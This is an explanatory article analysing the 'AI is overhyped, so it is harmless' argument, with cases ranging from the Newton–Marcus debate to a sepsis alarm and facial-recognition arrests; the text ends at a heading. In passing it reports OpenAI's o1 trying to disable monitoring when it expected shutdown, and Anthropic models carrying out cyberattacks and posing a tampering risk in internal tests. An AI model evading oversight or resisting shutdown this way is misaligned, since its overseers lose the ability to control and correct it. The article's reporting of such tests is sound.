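# "AI is overhyped, so it is harmless": the argument, and the comparison of AI skeptics with climate deniers and flat-earthers

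## Two separate questions: how capable AI is and how dangerous it is

"AI is overhyped, so it is harmless" is an argument made in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). It moves from a claim about capability, that AI systems do less than the companies selling them promise, to a claim about safety, that nobody needs to worry much about them. This step can be called the hype-to-harmless argument. Some commentators compare people who doubt AI's abilities or its dangers to climate change deniers and flat-earthers, while others say the warnings about AI are themselves a hoax.

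Most of this debate is about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. How much these systems can do and how much harm they can cause are separate questions. A car with failing brakes, for example, is both worse than advertised and more dangerous.

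### Four terms

Hype means claims about a technology's power or value that go beyond the evidence, so even a powerful technology can be overhyped. For example, some companies announce great things from AI and then have to hire people back. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, calls this the "Klarna effect", after the payments firm. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is among the best-known critics of LLMs.

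Capability is what an AI system can do on a stated kind of task at a stated date. In 2024 programmers were already using chatbots to write code, but chatbots were still miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", so "AI is capable" and "AI is weak" were both too vague to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains a more exact measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate how a system's chance of success changes with the time a task takes an expert. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025, the horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5's results were very uneven even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that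 take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Present harm is harm that AI systems, or people using them, already cause. One example is a scammer using a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, lists such scams alongside deepfake pornography, disinformation and surveillance.

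Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. One example is the chance that an AI system running a country's power grid resists its operators' attempts to turn it off. Such a risk can exist even if no such harm has happened yet, just as a house that has never burned down can still be worth insuring.

### Four positions

Someone can think AI is capable and dangerous, capable and harmless, limited and dangerous, or limited and harmless. People hold each of these positions, at least for some kinds of AI and some kinds of danger.

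Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thinks AI is both capable and dangerous. In the Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), he predicted that AI would transform human life, with great benefits and great harm. He wrote that the main reason to distrust technology companies is that they might succeed in building what they are trying to build.

Marcus thinks LLMs are both weak and dangerous. In his reply to Newton, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), he calls them "wildly overrated" and "already dangerous, despite their limits".

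Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, come closest to holding that AI is both capable and safe. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, says they see AI as a powerful and potentially beneficial technology that is not going to kill everyone. They don't expect catastrophe, but they do worry about present harms, especially from systems that predict who should get healthcare or who will commit a crime, and they want regulation. President Trump comes near the same position for different reasons. In September 2026, while researchers and lawmakers were calling for stronger safeguards, he said that AI was transforming the economy and that the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). But this is a statement about priorities,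 and someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous could also make it.

The argument that AI is harmless because it is overhyped depends on the view that AI is both weak and safe. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of modern AI, comes closest to holding this view. Both Marcus and Riley report that LeCun has said LLMs "suck", and Marcus names him among those who play down AI's risks. Describing LeCun this way relies partly on an opponent's account. The description also applies only to his view of the LLMs of that time, since Riley notes that LeCun thinks breakthroughs elsewhere in AI may yet produce human-level systems.

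| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Capable** | Casey Newton: AI will transform life, for good and ill | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on catastrophic risk only |
| **Weak** | Gary Marcus: LLMs are overrated and already do harm | Yann LeCun, on the LLMs of 2024 |

Capability skeptics, in the bottom row, doubt that AI systems can do what others claim, or soon will. Risk skeptics, in the right-hand column, doubt that AI poses a given danger, whatever they think of its abilities. The same person can be in different columns for different dangers. Riley observes that Marcus has explicitly played down the risk of doom while stressing harms that already exist. But Marcus also wrote, in his reply to Newton, that even a 5% chance that he is wrong about progress slowing would be reason to prepare at once.

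### The dispute of December 2024

Newton's essay appeared on 5 December 2024, shortly after he attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government discussed the future of AI. He was struck by how much the outside critics, who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters, differed from the inside critics, who work on it or study it. He wrote that the outside critics hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while the inside critics believe that it "is real and dangerous". Newton sided with the inside critics.

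Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that was likely to sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in the following year. Newton also kept a growing file of uses, including software that detects tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, as evidence of danger. Moses said that hostile attempts on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. The quotation doesn't include the share of attempts that used AI, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers gave o1 reason to expect a shutdown and told it that someone was monitoring its actions, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton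 thought this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had left the model free to misbehave.

Newton complained that skeptics focused on what AI did badly while engineers kept improving what it could do at its best. Marcus had published questions that the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, but by 2023 GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers had probably trained the newer models on those questions, and that the models still got slight variations wrong.

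The "phony comfort" of the title is the expectation that the AI business will collapse and the whole subject will go away. That is close to the argument that AI is harmless because it is overhyped, but Newton quoted nobody who made that argument. He associated the view with Marcus, then conceded that Marcus did not quite hold it and only gave ammunition to people who did. Near the end he granted that both camps think AI could go very badly. His more durable point is that critics who call AI useless lose the trust of everyone whose own experience with the tools shows otherwise. Danilo Campos had made the same point a year earlier, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog.

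In Newton's division, "real and dangerous" is the table's capable-and-dangerous cell. "Fake and sucks" covers the weak row, but the talk of comfort implies that everyone in that row leans towards thinking AI is safe. The division therefore leaves out people who think AI is weak but dangerous, or capable but safe.

Most of those who answered Newton held that AI is both weak and dangerous. Marcus replied within a day and called the choice Newton offered a false dichotomy. He wrote that a system with no grasp of facts can still produce propaganda and deepfakes, and that an army might pick targets with a system that makes things up. Like Newton, he wanted regulation, and he also wanted a global treaty. He distinguished doubt about LLMs from doubt about AI as a whole, which Newton had treated as the same. Marcus expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people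 across most mental work, to arrive eventually, but he did not expect it soon, or from giving LLMs more data and computing power. On this view, Newton's examples prove less than they seem to, since some may come from special-purpose systems that rely little on the technology behind chatbots.

Newton defended himself in a follow-up, *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, and Marcus answered again in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. Marcus wrote that few skeptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022, and that the argument was about whether that pace had continued. He listed his past predictions, which covered both AI's weaknesses and its harms. In 2022 he had warned that making models bigger would stop yielding worthwhile gains, and that chatbots would play a part in people's deaths, which he says began to happen in 2023. Marcus was assessing his own predictions, though he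 admitted that machines had beaten a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas sooner than he expected.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024), Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, described two ways a new technology can go wrong. It may work as intended, but on a much larger scale and with results that nobody expected. Or its market may grow until important institutions depend on it, while its basic flaws remain. His example of the second was ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that police departments bought and that, by his account, never became accurate enough to rely on. He agreed with Newton that skeptics had often announced what AI could not do and then refused to admit how fast it was improving. But AI's promoters had a poor record too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medicine should stop training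 radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf argued that wrong predictions should get less leeway the more money and power they have behind them.

In *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, the technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) complained that Newton was asking the wrong questions. He said that sorting critics by whether they find AI real or fake leaves out who pays for it, who profits and whom it hurts. A count of ChatGPT's users doesn't show why a company offers the product or how it fits the company's business. This is a fair objection to Newton's evidence, and it also applies to the two-by-two table, which has no row for money or power.

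Paris Marx (2024), in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, agreed with Marcus that AI can both "suck" and be dangerous, and added that it can be real in one application and fake in another. But Marx disagreed with Marcus about whether human-level AI will ever exist. Marx saw AGI as a science-fiction dream and argued that officials who take it seriously end up with regulation that suits the industry.

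Riley, who counts himself an AI skeptic, tried to map the whole movement. He used nine headings:

- cognitive scientists, who doubt that LLMs can reason or form abstractions as people do
- neuroscientists and linguists, who study how far a command of language amounts to understanding
- critics of AI art and literature
- critics of AI in schools
- scholars around DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, who see AI as a tool of oppression
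- "neo-Luddite" commentators, who attack the industry's business model and its effect on labor
- the "Princeton School" of Narayanan, Kapoor and the journalist Timothy Lee
- technical skeptics, who probe what the tools can and cannot do
- Marcus, who has a heading to himself because he fits several of the others

Riley asked whether the members of each of the eight groups believe that AI is fake or sucks. His answer was no for seven groups and "Kind of" for the neo-Luddites, who include the writer Ed Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, both from the neo-Luddite group. The Princeton School comes closest to the view that AI is both capable and safe, which Newton's division left out. Riley listed Willison among the technical skeptics, and Willison thought the description fitted him. Riley warned that the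 list was only his own impression of a movement he belongs to, so it is good evidence that these positions exist but no evidence of how many people hold each one.

Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026, two years after the exchange, the newest models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. They were still weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

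## The argument from "overhyped" to "harmless", step by step

The argument that AI is harmless because it is overhyped has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is less powerful than its sellers claim.
2. Only AI as powerful as its sellers claim could do serious harm.
3. So AI will not do serious harm.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, at least for as long as the premises stay true. But people who argue this way usually state only the first premise and the conclusion. "It's just hype, so relax" leaves out the second premise, which the conclusion depends on most. The first premise is often true and easy to support with examples, such as the companies that let staff go for AI and then had to hire people back. But those examples don't show how powerful AI has to be to do serious harm.

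An overhyped AI system can do less than its seller claims. That guarantees it is too weak to cause a particular harm only if the harm requires at least as much as the seller claims the system can do. Suppose a company says its model can do a month of an expert's work unaided, the model can really do a week of it, and a certain kind of break-in takes an expert two days. The company has exaggerated about fourfold, but the model can still do the break-in.

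The value of *n* also differs from harm to harm. It is very low for writing a convincing phishing email and high for seizing a country's power grid and holding it against its operators. So the second premise may be true of some harms, but it is very hard to defend for all of them.

### How much a shortfall reduces the danger

Suppose a seller claims that a system succeeds at some harmful task 90% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Suppose also that an attacker can try five times, that the tries are independent, and that one success is enough. The chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. At the advertised rate, it would be 99.999%. In this example, the system is almost as dangerous as advertised even though each try is less than half as likely to succeed.

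The result is very different if the harm needs five successes in a row, as a long plan might.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in five | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (claimed) | 99.999% | 59% |
| 40% (true) | 92% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |

In this example, the second premise is close to true for harms that need a long chain of steps to go right, because the gap between 90% and 40% makes a likely disaster very unlikely. The premise is badly wrong for harms that need only one success, which include most scams and attempts to guess a way into a computer network. Software can repeat these attempts with little effort, and even a system that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries.

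The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, and GPT-5's uneven results in METR's tests cast doubt on that. If "40%" means that a system always gets into 40% of networks and never gets into the rest, five tries at one network are no better than one. But an attacker who doesn't care which network they rob can try five different ones, which brings the chance of getting into at least one back to 92%.

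### What a seller's boast is evidence of

Some people go further and treat the hype itself as a sign that the technology is weak. Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why this is usually a mistake. Suppose that sellers call a product strong with probability 0.95 if it is strong, and with probability 0.90 if it is not. Someone who starts at even odds and then hears the boast should now think the product strong with probability

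(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

The boast moves the estimate from 50% to about 51%. Sellers nearly always boast, so the boast says almost nothing about the product.

A buyer who believed the advertisement and then learns how freely sellers boast should go back to their estimate from before the advertisement, which here is 50%, but has no reason to go lower. A boast would be evidence of weakness only if sellers of weak products boasted more often than sellers of strong ones. With these numbers, silence would be more informative than a boast, because it would lower the estimate to 33%.

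A test gives evidence about whether a product is strong or weak. If strong products pass a test 80% of the time and weak ones pass it 20% of the time, a product that began with even odds of being strong has an 80% chance after a pass and a 20% chance after a failure. When a company promises that AI will run its customer service and then hires the staff back, that is a kind of failed test. It is real evidence about AI in customer service, but much weaker evidence about AI that writes malicious code.

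### Three slips

People can also go wrong before they ever reach the second premise, by making the first one say more than it does.

One mistake in the argument is to go from "less than claimed" to "little". A technology can fall short of its seller's promises and still bring a large change. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that people have begun using AI to break into computer systems, that AI systems have begun breaking into them on their own, without any malice, and that neither trend needs a major breakthrough in AI. If he is right, someone could reject every grand promise about future AI and still have good reason to worry about hacking.

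Another step is from "now" to "later". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call it the "Crux of Time Illusion" in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI. The argument is usually that dangerous AI is decades or centuries away, so working on its dangers today is a waste. They reply that safety methods may also take a long time to develop, that dangerous systems might arrive early, and that waiting is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The survey is not a neutral guide to skeptical arguments, since Yampolskiy has long warned about AI and it sets out to sort them by the mistake in each. It does include a better objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared early safety work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. But even if he was right that early work isn't useful, it wouldn't follow that AI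 will be harmless.

The last mistake is to infer from overpriced shares that the technology is weak. Hackaday's *AI For The Skeptics* (2026) compares the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and recalls the sock-puppet mascot of Pets.com, an online pet shop. Pets.com closed in 2000, but people went on to buy enormous amounts of pet food online. A share price reflects how much profit investors expect a company to make. It can collapse because the product doesn't work, or because rivals sell an equally good product for less, which makes the technology spread faster. A crash might slow the next generation of AI by cutting off its funding, but existing models would work as well as before.

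### "Too weak for this harm, at this date"

Weakness can still be a good reason to think that an AI system is safe. The argument needs to name the harm, the system and the date:

1. This harm needs a certain ability.
2. The systems that exist on this date do not have that ability.
3. So these systems will not do this harm.

The seller's claims have dropped out. What matters is how *c* compares with *n*, and both premises are things that people can investigate.

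METR has reviewed an argument of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July, including one that it used only internally. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behavior. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

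Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. The review is a careful outside opinion and far from proof, but it shows that people who take catastrophic risk very seriously will accept an AI's weakness as a reason for calm when somebody has checked for it.

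Why a risk is low affects how long it will stay low. Good safeguards may still contain a stronger model, but if the risk is low because models aren't capable enough to cause the harm, every improvement in them reduces the margin of safety. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, a fourfold margin would last about seven months and a tenfold margin about a year. Real dangers aren't measured in hours, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a margin can disappear.

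METR's reviews of a different danger show that a risk can stay low while the margin of safety becomes much narrower. The danger is that AI takes over the research that produces better AI, and progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that this risk was very low, which covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. In June, METR (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated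 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misbehaving models also rose. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) described the company's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic extended that case to future models only within stated limits. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk that models will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

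Even a conclusion limited to a given date can be wrong, because testers may miss an ability that a model has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, partly because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A few months may also bring more progress than they used to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR study which estimated that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

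### Yann LeCun and the house cat

LeCun's comparison of AI with a cat is the best-known statement that sounds like the hype-to-harmless argument. In May 2024, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI wrote about the urgent need to learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that people should first have at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to build something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports his view that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that the AI of the time had none of these.

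Later that year Christopher Mims, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, interviewed LeCun, who called the idea of an AI threat "complete B.S." Many people repeated the phrase without the question. TechSpot, for example, reported that the newspaper had asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. But Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* reproduces the passage, in which Mims asked whether people should fear that AIs will *soon* grow so powerful that they pose a hazard. LeCun was dismissing a near-term danger. He also thought AI was a powerful tool.

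LeCun's argument was narrower than "overhyped, so harmless". He named a specific danger, AI much smarter than people, which does require very capable AI. He concluded that the problem was not urgent, but this depends on another assumption, that people would have enough time to work out how to control such systems after they saw how to build them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy attack this assumption by pointing out that safety methods may be slow to develop. LeCun's comparison with a cat doesn't support the assumption, though he may have had good reasons for it.

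LeCun's comparison with a cat is also a poor way to judge other dangers, because a program that knows nothing about the physical world can still write phishing emails or attack a computer network. His description is also partly out of date. A model that finishes a week of an expert's software work must be doing something that deserves to be called planning, at least within software. His point about the physical world has held up better.

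His view of language models had not softened by April 2026. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he treated them as essentially a dead end, and this time he used "complete BS" for the industry's bet of hundreds of billions of dollars that they will reach human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems with "world models", which predict the results of an action and can use those predictions to plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. World models and planning were two of the things he said a cat had and AI lacked, so if AMI Labs succeeds, it will remove part of his own 2024 reason for calm.

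### Eric Worrall and the broken end mill

A more recent example is Worrall (2026), *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, published in September 2026 on Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes mainstream climate science. Worrall's summary is that hacking a weak computer system "does not equal global doomsday". This is true, and it answers anyone who treats a single break-in as proof of coming extinction, but it leaves open how much damage many break-ins might do.

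Worrall responds to the fear that AI could help someone make a catastrophic virus by saying that "you don't need AI to devastate the world with a supervirus", because Australian scientists published the necessary research in 2001. He accepts that the catastrophe is possible but denies that AI adds to the danger, and he doesn't claim here that AI is weak. Whether he is right depends on how many more people could do such work with AI's help, which an old publication can't settle. He is also wrong to call the Australian virus a finished "world killing" virus, because it was a form of mousepox, a disease of mice.

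His other argument fits the pattern much more closely. He says AI could not copy itself and spread, because making even simple objects by machine is maddeningly difficult, as he knows from his own 3D printing and machining. In his view, the AI revolution would end when a 3 mm end mill (a small cutting tool) snapped and nobody delivered a new one. This is a reasonable objection to a story in which AI builds its own factories without human help. That would take a long chain of steps, and the table above shows how often a long chain fails when each step is unreliable. But an AI model is a computer file, so it can copy itself to another computer without machining anything. Worrall picked a version of the danger that needs a lot of physical skill, showed that AI lacks the skill, and applied the result to a version that needs much less.

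### Whether anyone really argues this way

Newton quoted nobody who held the full argument, and neither LeCun nor Worrall quite states it. It may therefore be a straw man, a weak position that its critics invented to refute.

The closest match is *New York Times Latest Example of AI Doom Fear is Silly*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Sundance (2026) responding to a newspaper article about OpenAI's AI and US government websites. Sundance says that "Spider crawling is essentially AI", meaning that AI is an advanced form of the programs that have long searched the web, and treats the fear of doom as silly. The argument depends on the word "essentially". In the same passage, Sundance explains that an advanced AI program can get around a password barrier, enter the database and take the information out, which most people would call a break-in. Sundance describes a danger in familiar terms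 and concludes from their familiarity that there is little to fear. However, the post dismisses only doom, and it also warns of an "expanded information war".

Other people who are hostile to talk of doom reject the inference. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, an article for the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) believes that AI companies promote fear for commercial reasons. He says AI still has real dangers, including cyberattacks, economic damage and control over what people can find out. Strom is discussing hype about AI's dangers, while the usual argument is about hype about its abilities, but he sees that companies' exaggeration doesn't make AI safe.

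So it would be a straw man to attribute the argument to Marcus, who holds nearly the opposite view, or to AI skeptics in general. It is fairer to treat the argument as a shortcut people take in conversation and comment threads, where nobody has to state the second premise. Most people would probably drop that premise if they saw it written down, but the shortcut can still affect what they worry about.

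### The same premise in reverse

"AI is dangerous, so the hype must be true" relies on the same premise as the hype-to-harmless argument, that only AI as powerful as its sellers claim could do serious harm. This is logically equivalent to saying that any AI that does serious harm must be that powerful. Someone who rejects the premise when a skeptic uses it can't then use it to prove that the sellers were right.

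A harm may reveal little about a system's ability. Suppose someone considers the two earlier figures, the seller's 90% and the lower 40%, equally likely, and then learns that an attacker with five tries succeeded at least once. That outcome had a 99.999% chance under the first figure and a 92% chance under the second, so the probability that the seller's figure is right rises only from 50% to 52%. If the attacker succeeded five times in a row, it rises to 98%. Harm is good evidence of ability when only an able system could have caused it. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's internal tests show that its models can carry out some cyberattacks, but not that the same models could replace a company's lawyers. Some harms happen because a system is bad at its job, and those are, if anything, evidence of weakness.

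A different mistake is "I dislike it, so it does not work". People have many reasons to dislike AI: companies trained it on artists' work without asking, it uses a lot of electricity, and employers may use it to cut jobs. None of these is evidence about what AI can do, and some apply only if it works. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator loses them because clients find its pictures good enough. Supporters who insist that the generator is useless make that loss harder to explain, and if they add that useless things are harmless, they contradict the illustrator's complaint.

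## How an oversold system can do harm

Some AI systems do harm because they are less capable than their buyers believe, so overhyping a system can make it harmful. A hospital that relies on a poor warning system, for example, would be safer if the system did everything its seller promised.

The usual account of this kind of harm has four steps. Someone makes an inflated claim about a system. An organization then adopts the system for decisions that matter, such as who gets treatment or who goes to jail. Its staff trust the system too much and don't check it enough. The errors then reach many people, because one program can make the same kind of mistake in hundreds of places.

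If a system makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong, and people catch a share *c* of the mistakes, the number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Hype can raise the number of decisions a system makes (*N*) and lower the share of its errors that staff catch (*c*), even though it doesn't change the error rate (*e*). Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 2% of them are wrong, and staff catch 90% of the errors. Then 200 errors get through. If the staff come to trust the system and catch only half, 1,000 get through, and if the organization also uses it five times as much, 5,000 do. More errors can get through even if the system improves. If the error rate falls to 1% but the staff relax and catch only half the errors, 500 get through instead of the original 200.

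A system can also do harm because it works well. When a scammer uses a chatbot to write an email, the victim loses money because the email is convincing. One way to distinguish this from harm caused by failure is to imagine the system improving while everything else stays the same. A better medical alarm would miss fewer sick patients, but a chatbot that wrote better malicious code would help criminals break into more computers.

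### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to spot sepsis quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The program used a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than chatbots.

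In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the program's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations. They reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the program raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. About 7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so for every 1,000 hospitalizations there were about 70 cases and 180 alerts, and only 22 or 23 of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

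In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The program also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a program that uses them can look accurate by flagging cases that doctors have already spotted.

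Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. Its correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But false alarms were still common. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, doctors would have had to follow up on between 24 and 69 alerts.

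In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one, according to Epic. The old version's results had also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

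These studies measured the accuracy of the tool's predictions, and didn't count patients who got worse care because of a missed or false alert. Doctors can recognize sepsis without an alarm, and some probably learned to ignore this one. So the case is strong evidence that a poor tool can spread widely before outsiders test it properly, but weaker evidence that the tool injured people.

### Arrests after a face match

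The harm is much easier to see when police rely on facial recognition. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, from St. Louis. A detective was looking for two men who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. He uploaded a blurry image of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and the program returned several names, including Gatlin's. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. When officers showed him six photos, he first pointed to another man, and a detective steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors later dropped all the charges.

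The Post looked for other cases like this. Of the 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to check, 15 had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence against them. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, seven of them Black. The 23 departments aren't a random sample, so these figures don't give a national rate.

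The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but nobody has independently tested its accuracy as police usually use it. Even a very low error rate can cause trouble in a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches an image to one innocent person in 100,000. The St. Louis system holds more than 250,000 mug shots, so a search would turn up two or three innocent people on average. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020 covered 49 million photos, according to the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025). At the same error rate, it would turn up about 490 innocent people, and every match would be wrong if the culprit weren't in the database.

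Robert Dillon's case shows how a match score can hide this problem. Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An investigator had told the local police that the suspect's photo was a "93% match" to Dillon, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The score measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same man, which could be much lower than 93% after a search through a large database.

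A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup. This wasn't independent evidence, because the program had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, and a witness was likely to choose him for the same reason. ACLU of Georgia's *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says police also failed to tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular customer. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents Dillon, so this is his side of the case. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States in which police relied on such software. The true number is probably higher, since most states don't require police to disclose that they used it.

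More cases reached the courts in 2026. In September a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over her arrest, alleging that North Dakota police had relied on a face match without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In November a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar suit go ahead, ruling that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, 2026, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*). The detective in the Kentucky case works for the police department in Florence, where the Post had already found four arrests without independent evidence.

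It's less clear how much of this is due to hype, because people can trust a system too much even when nobody has misled them about it. St. Louis had warned its officers that face matches were "nonscientific" and that they shouldn't base a decision on a match alone, but they did so anyway. Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it properly. In a 2012 study that the Post describes, fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints that a computer had put at the top of a list.

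Better software wouldn't have prevented all of the arrests either. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami after a program correctly identified him in a bank's video. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau was only a customer cashing a legitimate check. For the face match, *e* was zero, but the police arrested him because they didn't check the rest of the evidence.

### Where the critics differ

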